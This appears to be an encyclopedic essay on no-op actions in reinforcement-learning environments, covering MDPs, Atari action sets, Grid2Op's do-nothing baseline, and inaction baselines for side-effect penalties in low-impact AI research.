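# No-op actions in discrete reinforcement-learning action spaces

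## Discrete actions and three senses of doing nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. Many environments give the agent a short numbered list of actions, often including one that the designers label as doing nothing. This action is called the no-op, short for "no operation" (also written NOOP, noop or ∅). For example, *Lunar Lander*, a rocket-landing simulation maintained by the non-profit Farama Foundation, has four actions: 0 is "do nothing", and 1, 2 and 3 each fire one of the rocket's engines.

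The no-op has three uses. An agent may choose it as a move, for instance to wait for a gap in traffic. Experimenters randomise test games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s console whose games became a standard benchmark, by playing a random number of no-ops before the agent takes control. Researchers who study side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken no-ops instead. All three uses assume that "doing nothing" has a definite meaning, and whether it does depends on how an environment defines its actions.

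### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, then receives a reward and enters a new state.

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at either end and a small robot inside. As an MDP it has five parts:

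- The states are the five cells in which the robot can be.
- The actions are 0 (no-op), 1 (left) and 2 (right).
- The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ for a given state s and action a. Here every probability is 0 or 1. "Right" in cell 3 leads to cell 4 for certain, the no-op leaves the robot where it is, and "left" in cell 1 runs the robot into the wall, so that it stays in cell 1.
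- The reward is 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for everything else.
- The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Here γ = 0.9, so each step of delay takes a tenth off.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot could roll, its speed would have to be part of the state.

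A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end; in the corridor it starts in cell 1 and ends when the robot enters cell 5. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A robot that always moves right enters cell 5 on its fourth move and earns 0.9³ = 0.729. If it waits once on the way, it arrives one step later and earns 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

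The optimal value V(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where the sum runs over all next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Working backwards from the goal gives V(4) = 1, V(3) = 0.9, V(2) = 0.81 and V(1) = 0.729. V(5) is 0 because the episode is over. In cell 3, the Q-values are 0.9 for "right", 0.81 for the no-op and 0.729 for "left". An agent that has the Q-values for each cell can act optimally by taking the action with the highest one, without knowing anything else about the corridor.

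In the corridor, the no-op's Q-value is always 0.9 times V(s), solely because of the discount factor. With γ = 1, a late arrival earns as much as an early one, so all three actions, including waiting, have a Q-value of 1 in every cell. Sutton and Barto give a similar exercise in which a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and fails to improve. Elsewhere in the chapter they mention a common remedy, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. Mild discounting penalises waiting only slightly. In an example from Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so two idle steps reduce its value by about two per cent.

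### A discrete action is a numbered option

In software, the list of actions and the transition function are separate objects. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library that gives environments a common interface. A program passes an action to a function called "step", which uses the transition function to compute the next state and returns an observation and a reward. The list of actions is often a "Discrete" space, which the Farama Foundation's *Fundamental Spaces* defines as a set of consecutive integers.

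The transition function determines what an action does, regardless of the action's integer or its name in the documentation. Swapping the names "left" and "right" in the corridor's manual would not change how the robot moves, but swapping the two actions in the transition function would reverse its direction. The number of the no-op also varies between environments. It is 0 in Farama Foundation's *Environments*, which lists the eighteen joystick inputs of the Atari games, and 6 in CoGrid's *Actions*, which covers a set of grid worlds. In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, where a weak engine must get a car out of a valley, the nearest equivalent is action 1, "Don't accelerate". *Fundamental Spaces* warns that some wrappers, code that sits between agent and environment, assume that 0 always means the no-op. In Mountain Car, action 0 accelerates to the left, so such a wrapper would accelerate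 the car when its programmer meant to do nothing.

Some action lists don't include a no-op. A grid world in Sutton and Barto's chapter offers only north, south, east and west. The agent can still stay where it is by trying to move off the edge of the grid, but it receives a reward of −1.

In an MDP, the agent must choose an action at every step. The policy's probabilities over the available actions add up to 1, so none is left for not acting. Gymnasium works the same way. As Towers and colleagues point out, only "step" moves the simulation forward, so if the program sends nothing, the simulation does not advance. Even when the user has ruled out every option, the function that draws a random action from a Discrete space still returns a number, the smallest in the space. An agent must therefore send an action even to wait while the simulation continues, and designers who want to allow waiting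 have to supply an action for it.

How long a no-op lasts also depends on the experimental set-up. Atari experiments usually use frame skip, which means the environment repeats the chosen action for k video frames before the agent chooses again. With k = 4, a single no-op leaves the joystick at rest for four frames. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) report that k = 4 and k = 5 are common, and that frame skip simplifies the learning problem and speeds up execution. They advise researchers to count skipped frames when measuring training data, because the time scale on which an agent operates is an algorithmic choice. Some older versions of the Atari environments draw k at random from 2, 3 and 4 at every step, so the agent cannot know how long its no-op will last.

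### Null input, null effect, agent switched off

People mean at least three things when they say that an agent does nothing.

- Null input: the agent sends no command, as when a player leaves the joystick at rest.
- Null effect: the state after the step is the same as before it.
- Agent switched off: the world goes on as it would if the agent were inactive for that step, or had never run at all.

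Null input concerns what the agent sends, and null effect concerns two successive states. "Agent switched off" involves a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had been off, so a single episode is not enough to identify it.

In the corridor, the three senses of doing nothing give the same result because nothing moves except the robot. A robot in cell 3 that takes the no-op sends its wheels no command and stays in cell 3. If it had lost power for that step, it would also be in cell 3. But if "switched off" means that the robot had never run at all, it would still be in cell 1, so this version matches the others only while the robot has taken nothing but no-ops.

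Now the floor is a conveyor belt that carries the robot one cell to the right at every step, after the robot's own move. The table gives the cell where the robot ends up.

| From cell | Still floor: no-op | Still floor: left | Still floor: right | Belt: no-op | Belt: left | Belt: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
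| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The no-op is still a null input, but on the belt it changes the state in every cell. The action with a null effect in cells 2, 3 and 4 is "left", where the robot's wheels turn and it stays in place. In cell 1, "left" runs the robot into the wall, the belt then carries it to cell 2, and the no-op leads to cell 2 too. Anyone who saw only the states and rewards could not tell the bump from the wait, and the two have the same Q-value, 0.81. (On a grid that charges −1 for a bump, the rewards would give it away.)

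On the moving belt, a robot that only ever takes the no-op reaches cell 5 on the fourth step and earns 0.729, the same as it earned by walking the whole way on the still floor. In cell 4 the no-op and "right" both have a Q-value of 1, so waiting there is optimal. Frame skip magnifies the effect because the belt keeps moving during the skipped frames. If it advanced one cell per frame, with k = 4, a single no-op in cell 1 would finish the episode.

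On this belt the no-op has the same result as a power cut, since the belt carries a robot without power just as it carries a waiting one. Suppose instead that a sensor lets the belt run only while the robot's power light is on. The no-op still takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 4, but a robot without power stays in cell 3. The two belts have the same table, because the table has no column for a robot without power. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes what a reinforcement-learning researcher calls a model as a transition function plus a reward function. Neither function determines what would happen with the agent switched off unless the designers add that case as an action or a state. By contrast, null effect can be checked directly against the transition function, and null input against the documentation of what each number sends.

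The same splits occur in environments that researchers actually use. Mountain Car updates the car's speed by the rule

new velocity = velocity + (action − 1) × 0.001 − cos(3 × position) × 0.0025

In Mountain Car, action 1 turns off the engine, but gravity still acts on the car. If the car is at rest at position −1.0, on the left-hand slope, one such step gives it a velocity of about 0.0025 towards the valley, roughly two and a half times what the engine could add. Only a car at rest on the valley floor, near position −0.52, stays still. In Flatland, a railway simulation, action 0 is called "Do Nothing", and a moving train that receives it keeps moving. Stopping the train requires action 4.

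Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot distinguishes waiting from being shut down, though the robot stands still in both cases. The robot can search for empty cans, wait for people to bring it cans, or go home to recharge. Waiting never changes its battery level, the only state in the model, and earns a positive expected reward from the cans that arrive. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot shuts down and needs rescue, for a reward of −3.

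### Fact, choice or stand-in

One view is that the environment supplies the no-op, because the console was built so that an untouched joystick sends a particular signal, and the list of actions only records that signal. Another is that the designers choose it, since they draw up the list, write the transition function and decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Sutton and Barto discuss this boundary in an exercise about driving. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go, and they ask whether the choice among these is free. What counts as doing nothing depends on that choice. A car coasts when there is no pressure on the pedals, but a driver whose muscles receive no signal may leave a heavy foot on the accelerator.

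On a third view, the no-op stands in for a default policy, a rule for acting that represents what would normally be done. Always taking the no-op is one of many such rules.

On the belt, the three senses lead to different penalties. Suppose a designer penalizes the robot whenever its position differs from where it would be had it done nothing, and the robot starts the step in cell 3. If doing nothing means the no-op, the belt would have carried the robot to cell 4, so a robot that holds its place by walking left is penalized. If it means a null effect, the robot would still be in cell 3, so a robot that lets the belt carry it is penalized. If it means the default, and robots on this belt normally walk right, the robot would be in cell 5, so both are penalized.

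## The view that the environment supplies the no-op

If the environment supplies the no-op, the no-op existed before anyone listed the actions. For example, a joystick has a resting position, and the weather carries on when nobody interferes with it. Most researchers who rely on this idea assume it without arguing for it, but their work contains reasons to believe it.

### The joystick at rest

Players controlled most games on the Atari 2600, released in 1977, with a joystick that had a single "fire" button. According to *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024), a series of pins signals to the processor which of nine positions the stick is in, three on each axis. The button is either up or down, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible signals. Atari researchers use these 18 signals as actions today, and the Farama Foundation numbers them as follows.

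| Stick position | Button up | Button down |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 (NOOP) | 1 |
| Up | 2 | 10 |
| Right | 3 | 11 |
| Left | 4 | 12 |
| Down | 5 | 13 |
| Up and right | 6 | 14 |
| Up and left | 7 | 15 |
| Down and right | 8 | 16 |
| Down and left | 9 | 17 |

Action 0 is the signal that the Atari console receives when nobody touches the controller. The number is a convention, but the signal comes from the hardware. Stella, an emulator that runs Atari games on modern computers, reproduces the console's 18 signals. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ALE, which is built on Stella and lets a program play hundreds of Atari games through one interface.

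Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test whether one agent could cope with many tasks. They looked for tasks that were varied, interesting and created by an independent party, so that the tests would be "free of experimenter's bias". A researcher who writes both an algorithm and its test may unintentionally write a test that suits the algorithm. The programmers of the Atari games were making entertainment and had no algorithm to favour. Machado and colleagues repeat the point, as do Farebrother and Castro.

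These authors claim that the games were designed independently of reinforcement-learning researchers. They do not discuss the no-op, but the argument also applies to it. The programmers of *Space Invaders* decided what happens when the player lets go of the stick decades before the ALE existed.

The ALE also makes the effect of the no-op easy to check, because it can save and restore the emulator's complete state. Anyone can return to the same moment in a game, play the no-op and see what follows. Bellemare and colleagues made a similar comparison in a program that planned by simulating possible moves. The program tried the actions available at a given moment and kept only one of any group that led to the same emulator state. In *Beam Rider*, for example, pushing the stick down does nothing, and neither does pressing the button when the player has already fired a bullet. A program can therefore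 find out which actions have the same result as the no-op without using the documentation.

Some features of the action space come from the ALE rather than the hardware. People originally played *Pong* and *Breakout* with a paddle, but the ALE gives these games the joystick's actions, so the stick at rest is a feature of the ALE and not of the original game. The ALE can also offer a shorter list of actions for each game, and Farebrother and Castro have added a continuous joystick. But in all of these cases the emulator still receives one of the same 18 signals.

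### Off for one step, or never on

Most environments have no joystick, so a more general version of the view is that an agent does nothing when it has the same effect on the world as an agent that is switched off.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want to penalise agents for side effects. They assume that the environment has a special no-op with "the same effect as the agent being turned off" during that time step. In the notation of the transition function:

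p(s′ | s, no-op) = p(s′ | s, agent off)

They give no argument for this. Later in the paper they write that there are several ways to define inaction, and they choose a policy that always takes the no-op.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, go further back. They want to give a powerful AI an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, and stop it from changing the world much along the way. The AI maximises

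U = u − μR

where u measures success at the goal, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To measure impact, they need a world to compare with. They call it the "most natural" choice to use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on.

The obvious problem is that people who build an AI will turn it on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. (Krakovna and colleagues describe the same definition with X standing for the AI staying off.) The probability of any event A in the world without the AI is then

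P(A | ¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X)

If the signal were certain to get through, P(¬X) would be 0 and the fraction would be undefined, but any probability above 0 is enough to define it. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the probability that the gas blocks the signal and it rains in London tomorrow is 0.4 in a million. The probability of rain given that the AI stays off is then 0.4. If the gas blocked one signal in a billion, the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor and the answer would still be 0.4. So the designers can be almost certain that their AI will start and still have a well-defined world to compare it with.

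The two definitions can give very different results because Krakovna and colleagues' removes a single action and keeps everything the agent has done so far, while Armstrong and Levinstein's removes the agent's whole history. Suppose a household robot opens a window at nine o'clock and it starts to rain at ten. Under the first definition, the robot is off for the step at ten, but the window is still open and the floor gets wet. Under the second, nobody ever turned the robot on, so the window is shut and the floor stays dry.

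A baseline world without the agent removes its presence as well as its actions. An AI that always took the no-op would still use electricity, and people might behave differently because they knew it was running. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the worlds with and without the AI on millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, but they leave out the AI's own electricity consumption. They also suggest putting the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. Neither precaution would be necessary if an idle AI had the same effects as an absent one.

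Both definitions seem to describe facts about the world because they don't mention a task, a reward or a list of actions. Whether a machine has power or a signal got through a wire is a physical question, so two researchers with different aims should give the same answer. For the one-step definition, they could even test this by cutting the power for a moment and watching what happens.

The never-on definition is harder to test. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, people would probably doubt their probability estimates and try again. Blocking the signal would therefore probably just make the AI start a little late. To get a world with no AI, they have to exclude the second attempt themselves, since nothing physical prevents it. They point to possible methods but leave the details to other work.

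### Worlds with their own dynamics

Defining the no-op as what happens when the agent is switched off is most useful when the environment changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe such changes with an inaction function, I(s), which gives the next state if the agent follows the inaction policy, such as always taking the no-op, from state s. In a static environment, where only the agent causes change, I(s) = s. On the moving conveyor belt, I(1) = 2, I(2) = 3, I(3) = 4 and I(4) = 5.

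The function can express both "off for one step" and "off since the start". If the robot starts in cell 1 of the belt and walks left three times, the first step takes it to cell 2, and it stays there for the next two steps.

- If the robot had been off for the last step only, it would be in I(2) = cell 3.
- If it had been off since the start, it would be in I(I(I(1))) = cell 4.

The robot is actually in cell 2, so both comparisons show that it made a difference, but they give different sizes for that difference. Applying I repeatedly like this requires a deterministic environment. If the belt sometimes jammed, inaction could lead to any of several states, each with its own probability.

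If the environment supplies the no-op, I(s) is like a law of motion, which researchers discover by leaving the world alone and watching it. Some designers use the no-op for this purpose. oasys-mas' *Baselines*, part of the documentation for a firefighting simulation, includes a policy that takes no action in any state. Its developers use it to show how the fires develop without interference and whether outside factors alone can earn rewards.

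Electricity grids are a larger example. The French grid operator RTE publishes Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which each step covers five minutes. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the grid keeps changing regardless of what the agent does. Consumption and production vary, and maintenance and faults take lines out of service. The agent can connect or disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside substations, or change how much power stations produce. If a line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects automatically, and its power flows through other lines, which may then overload too. The episode ends when some consumers lose their supply.

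Grid2Op comes with a "do-nothing agent" that ignores its observations and, at every step, returns an action made from an empty dictionary, which requests no changes. This supports the view better than the Atari list does. A numbered list has a no-op only if its designers include one, whereas a Grid2Op action is a collection of changes, which can be empty unless the designers explicitly forbid it.

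RTE notes in the agent's documentation that, unlike in most reinforcement-learning environments, "doing nothing is often the best solution". van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that intervening too often in a safe grid makes it less stable. An agent must also wait before changing the same line or substation again, so an unnecessary change can leave it with fewer options when a problem occurs.

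Many Grid2Op agents therefore do nothing most of the time. They use an activation threshold, which van der Sar and colleagues trace to one of the winners of a 2019 competition. The learned part of the agent takes over only when the most heavily loaded line exceeds a set share of its capacity, which averaged 93 per cent across the agents in their survey. Until then, the program sends the do-nothing action. Some agents first simulate the do-nothing action and check the resulting load. In effect, they calculate I(s) at every step and intervene only when I(s) looks dangerous.

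RTE has run competitions under the name "Learning to Run a Power Network" since 2019. The first used an earlier simulator, and the later ones have used Grid2Op. In the 2020 edition, Marot and colleagues scored competitors against the do-nothing agent on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the start |
| 0 | Same result as the do-nothing agent |
| 80 | Grid kept running to the end of the scenario |
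| 100 | As for 80, with operating costs a further 20 per cent lower |

Scores were averages over 24 week-long scenarios. The winning agent scored 59.26 in the track where an opponent disconnected lines and 51.06 in the track that varied the share of renewable energy.

An agent that keeps the grid running may get no credit if doing nothing would also have kept it running. In *0 Score Issue*, a forum thread from the competition's practice version, the participant djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had completed a scenario without a blackout had scored 0. The answer was that the agent was equivalent to doing nothing, which had also succeeded in that scenario.

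The simulator determines how the do-nothing agent performs in a given scenario, and Grid2Op's scoring code includes a step for collecting its results. The competition organisers chose to score that performance as 0. RTE describes the same agent as a "lower bound" for competitors, but an agent that intervenes badly can score far below it.

Bellemare and colleagues found that taking no action also beat all their learning agents in the Atari games *Double Dunk*, *Journey Escape* and *Tennis*, because an agent that doesn't play doesn't lose any points. In *Tennis*, an agent can go forever without serving, so they had to limit the length of an episode.

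### What defenders of the view must show

The environment determines which action is the no-op only if null input, null effect and "agent switched off" all refer to the same action. If they refer to different actions, someone has to choose which sense to use.

The first problem for this view is null effect. On a power grid, demand changes every few minutes, so no action, including the empty one, leaves the state the same. Defenders can reply that an action has no effect if it leads to I(s), the state the world would have reached with the agent off. This reading is reasonable, but it no longer treats null effect as a separate sense. This reading also counts other actions as no-ops. A Grid2Op tutorial gives the example of reconnecting a power line that is already connected, which has the same result as doing nothing. That equivalence holds only while the line is connected, so a defender could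 require the no-op to match I(s) in every state. But pushing the stick down in *Beam Rider* never does anything, so it also meets this requirement and differs from the no-op only in its signal.

On the original console, sending no command amounts to being switched off, because a player who holds the stick in the centre sends the same signal as one who has left the room, and the game carries on in the same way. In the emulator, it depends on what "off" means. If the agent's program stops, the game stops too, whereas a no-op moves the game forward. Defenders of this view therefore have to say that "off" means the game going on without a player.

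Krakovna and colleagues mention two small grid worlds whose designers gave the off switch different effects. In one, it ends the episode. In the other, it leaves the agent stuck while the episode continues. A series of no-ops resembles only the second case, so Krakovna and colleagues' assumption that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off can hold in the second world and fail in the first.

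## The view that the no-op is the designer's choice

On the view that the no-op is the designer's choice, an environment has a no-op only because somebody added an action, defined its transitions and called it a no-op, just as the designers of those two grid worlds decided what happens when the agent is off. The argument is partly mathematical, since the definition of an MDP doesn't single out any action, and partly based on practice, since people who build and use environments add, remove and redefine no-ops to suit their purposes.

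### Renaming the actions

An MDP is usually written as a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ), where A is the set of actions. Nothing in this definition marks an action as a no-op, and an algorithm that computes optimal values treats all actions the same way.

Suppose someone shuffles the names of the actions separately in every state. Write σₛ for the shuffle in state s, so that action a now does what σₛ(a) used to do there. The new environment has the functions

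p̃(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, σₛ(a))

r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, σₛ(a), s′)

The optimal values V(s) are the same in the new environment when γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite. Substituting the old values into the new equation for Q-values gives Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, σₛ(a)), so each state has the same Q-values as before in a different order. The largest Q-value in each state is therefore still V(s), which means the old values satisfy the new equations. Under these conditions, the equations have only one solution.

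In cell 3 of the corridor on the still floor, the Q-values were 0.9 for "right", 0.81 for the no-op and 0.729 for "left". If we swap the names "right" and "no-op" in that cell alone, the action called "no-op" moves the robot to cell 4 and has a Q-value of 0.9, so the largest value stays the same. The three names can be assigned in six ways in each cell, and the robot acts in four cells, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 versions of this corridor. V(1) is 0.729 in all of them.

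Renaming actions does change the result of a policy that refers to an action by name. In the original corridor, a robot that always takes the no-op stays in cell 1 and earns nothing. If the names "no-op" and "right" are swapped in every cell, the same policy takes the robot to cell 5 and earns 0.729. An inaction rollout, the sequence of states that follows from taking only no-ops, therefore depends on a label that the tuple doesn't contain, and so does any side-effect penalty that uses such a rollout.

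This result shows only that the optimal values contain no information about the label, but the transition function might still contain some.

### Recovering a no-op from the dynamics

Someone who receives the corridor with its actions renamed A, B and C can try each action in every cell and find that one of them never moves the robot. The label "no-op" is therefore redundant, and a defender of the previous view can say that the environment supplied the no-op.

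This reply needs a rule that identifies the no-op from the transition function without using action names. The three simple candidates below and the worlds used to test them don't come from published methods, but the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

- **No change:** the action that leaves the state the same in every state, so that p(s | s, a) = 1 for all s.
- **Least influence:** the action whose next state is closest, on average, to the next states that the other actions would produce.
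- **Alike everywhere:** the action that moves the robot by the same distance in the same direction from every state.

Each test world is a walled room of 5 × 5 cells with five actions: no-op, up, down, left and right. Distances count steps along the grid. In the static room, only the robot moves. In the belt room, the middle row is a conveyor belt that carries the robot one cell to the right after the robot's own move. In the third room, a character like the one in the video game *Snake* replaces the robot. Pressing a key turns the character and moves it one cell that way. With no key pressed, it moves one cell in the direction it already faces, so the state has to include that direction.

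| Room | No change | Least influence | Alike everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No-op | No-op | No-op |
| Belt | No action qualifies | "Left" on most of the belt, no-op elsewhere | No action qualifies |
| Moving character | No action qualifies | No-op in open cells, often an arrow key beside a wall | An arrow key, or the no-op if movement is measured from where the character faces |

The three rules give the same result in the static room. In an open cell, for instance, the no-op's next state is one step from each of the other four actions' next states, an average distance of 1. The next state for "up" is one step from the no-op's and two steps from each of the other three, an average of 1.75.

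Even in a static world, though, the action a rule identifies as the no-op can depend on which other actions are available. If a game has a second useless action, such as pushing the stick down in *Beam Rider*, the no-change rule can't distinguish it from the no-op. The least-influence rule can even select the wrong action. Suppose a robot in a long, still corridor can stay, walk one cell to the right or run two. "Walk" leaves it one cell from where each alternative would, while "stay" and "run" average 1.5 cells, so the rule selects "walk".

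In the belt room, no action leaves the state unchanged in every cell, because the belt moves an idle robot and "left" moves a robot that is off the belt. If we apply the rule one cell at a time, the no-op in the middle of the belt is "left". As in the corridor, this action has a null effect but is not a null input.

The least-influence rule also gives "left" there. From the middle of the belt, the no-op moves the robot one cell to the right, "right" moves it two cells to the right, and "left" leaves it in the same cell. "Up" and "down" take the robot off the belt before the belt moves, so it ends up in the cell directly above or below. The average distance to the other outcomes is 1.25 for "left" and 1.5 for the no-op. If the belt moved before the robot, it would carry the robot one cell to the right whatever the action, and the no-op would have the lowest average distance, 1. The rule's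 result therefore depends on whether the designer's code moves the robot or the belt first.

The alike-everywhere rule fails in the belt room because a waiting robot moves when it is on the belt and stands still elsewhere. A looser rule that picks the most consistent action does better. The no-op's most common effect, leaving the robot in place, occurs in 21 of the 25 cells, compared with 17 for the most common effect of "right", the next most consistent action.

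The moving character reverses this. The no-op always has the same result as the key for the direction the character faces. Away from the walls, these two actions tie for least influence, and only the no-op is in the tie whichever way the character faces. Beside a wall, the key that pushes the character into the wall can have less influence than the no-op. If the character is halfway up the left wall and facing right, "left" keeps it in its cell, one step from every other action's outcome, so its average distance is 1, while the no-op's is 1.25. The room has 100 states, counting the direction the character faces. The no-op has the least influence, alone or in a tie, in 56 of them and each arrow key in 29, so the no-op has the least influence most often, but not in every state. The loose version of alike everywhere gives the opposite answer. The key "right" moves the character one cell to the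 right in 80 states, while no single result of the no-op occurs in more than 20. If results are measured relative to the direction the character faces, the no-op moves it one cell forward in 80 states, and no single result of "right" occurs in more than 20.

So the reply succeeds for worlds that change only when the agent acts, because there the no-op can be recovered from the dynamics. In worlds that change on their own, which action counts as the no-op depends on the rule, the other available actions, the order of updates or how the designer describes positions. Two of the rules also need a distance between states, which the tuple doesn't include. The "alike everywhere" rule needs each action to keep its identity across states, and renaming the actions separately in each state removes that identity.

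### Lists with and without a no-op

If the dynamics settled the matter, similar worlds would have similar lists. The documentation of some common environments shows otherwise.

| Environment | Actions | Labelled no-op? |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Do nothing, or fire one of three engines | Yes |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | Push the cart left or right | No |
| FrozenLake (cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole) | Left, down, right, up | No |
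| Minigrid (small rooms with doors and keys) | Turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done | No |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (small tests of unsafe behaviour) | Left, right, up, down | An optional extra in some worlds |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games with unexplained rules) | Up to seven numbered actions, depending on the game, and a reset | No |

Whether the world moves on its own doesn't fully predict whether designers include a no-op. FrozenLake and ARC-AGI-3 fit the expected pattern, since nothing happens in them between the player's moves, so waiting would be pointless, and they leave the no-op out. CartPole is an exception because the pole falls whether or not the agent acts, yet the agent can't choose to apply no force, even though that is physically possible. The closest it can come is to alternate between the two pushes. Minigrid is an exception in the other direction.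 Its "done" action is for an agent to declare that it has finished, but it has no effect in most Minigrid tasks, so there it is effectively a no-op.

AI Safety Gridworlds is the clearest case. The code for some of its worlds has a setting that adds a no-op to the four moves, so the experimenter can include or omit the no-op without changing the room or its physics.

Users change the lists as well. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) collects examples from video game competitions and research. It uses "action space shaping" to mean any change to the original list that aims to make learning easier, such as removing actions, merging several buttons into one action, or replacing a continuous control like a mouse with a few fixed steps. The research version of the shooter *Doom* has 38 buttons and five continuous controls. One winning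 entry cut these to 256 discrete actions and another to 6. The winner of a contest on *Obstacle Tower*, a 3D platform game, used 12 of 54 possible combinations.

Some competitors in a *Minecraft* contest removed buttons and also set "attack" to be always on, which helped their agents gather resources. The character then attacks even when the agent presses nothing else, so the agent's action list no longer includes a null input, though the game itself has not changed.

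In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, by contrast, only some of the hundreds of basic actions are available at any moment. In experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, choosing an unavailable action resulted in a no-op, so the set of actions that did nothing changed from moment to moment.

A defender of the previous view can reply that designers choose only whether to offer a no-op, not what it is. This seems right for CartPole, where anyone who added a no-op would surely make it a push of zero force. The reply fails for the *Minecraft* agents, whose "nothing" action includes an attack.

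### Minimal action sets in Atari

Most researchers give their Atari agents the ALE's "minimal action set" for each game instead of all 18 of the console's joystick signals, which were part of the evidence that the environment supplies the no-op. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes this shorter list as the actions "judged 'minimal' to play a given game" and warns that the choice of list can greatly affect performance.

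Farebrother and Castro give the size of the minimal action set for 60 games. Half of the games keep all 18 actions. The other half range from 3 in *Freeway* and *Skiing* to 16 in *Journey Escape*, with 4 in *Breakout* and 6 in *Pong*. These sets are not always strictly minimal, since Kanervisto and colleagues use *Pong* as an example of a short list and describe its choices as up, down and stay.

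The Farama Foundation explains that the shorter lists leave out actions "that don't have an effect in the game". The list for *Breakout* includes fire, right, left and the no-op, which a literal reading would exclude. The description makes sense only if "no effect" means "the same effect as the no-op". In *Breakout*, pushing the stick up is equivalent to leaving it alone, so the ALE's programmers could have kept "up" instead of the no-op without changing the game. This is the renaming argument in practice.

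These lists have also changed over time. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) record a correction to the minimal set for *Pong* in 2017. A February 2022 release changed the default for the newest versions of the Atari environments from all 18 actions to the minimal set, to match what most researchers had done since DQN, the 2015 program that made Atari a standard test for neural networks. "ALE/Breakout-v5" could therefore have 18 actions or 4, depending on the installed release. For some games, the list can also vary with the difficulty setting.

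Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that the minimal action sets of some games differed between versions of the standard Atari library, which caused a problem in reproducing a *Breakout* result. Published action counts would not have revealed the difference, since *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) and Farebrother and Castro (2024) both give 4 actions for *Breakout*.

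The designer's choice of action list affects how often an untrained agent does nothing, because such an agent acts more or less at random. In *Breakout*, the ALE turns any action with a leftward or rightward component into a paddle movement. Of the 18 actions in the full set, six move the paddle left, six move it right and six leave it where it is. The minimal set has four actions, and two of them, the no-op and "fire", leave the paddle where it is. A random agent therefore keeps the paddle still on a third of its steps with the full set and on half with the minimal set.

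Toromanoff and colleagues use all 18 actions in every game, as Machado and colleagues had recommended. They argue that this removes game-specific knowledge and makes results easier to reproduce. They concede that in *Breakout*, where the player must press "fire" to serve the ball, an agent with more actions to try will probably take longer to learn to do so.

They retested Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN, under the recommended conditions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human world record, its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61. We can't tell from this test how much of the fall came from the longer list of actions, because they also added sticky actions, which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action, and stopped telling the agent when it lost a life.

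### What removing actions does to learning

To isolate the effect of the available actions, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents on the same games with different action sets. They mostly used PPO, a common learning algorithm, and reported most results as learning curves, which plot the score over training.

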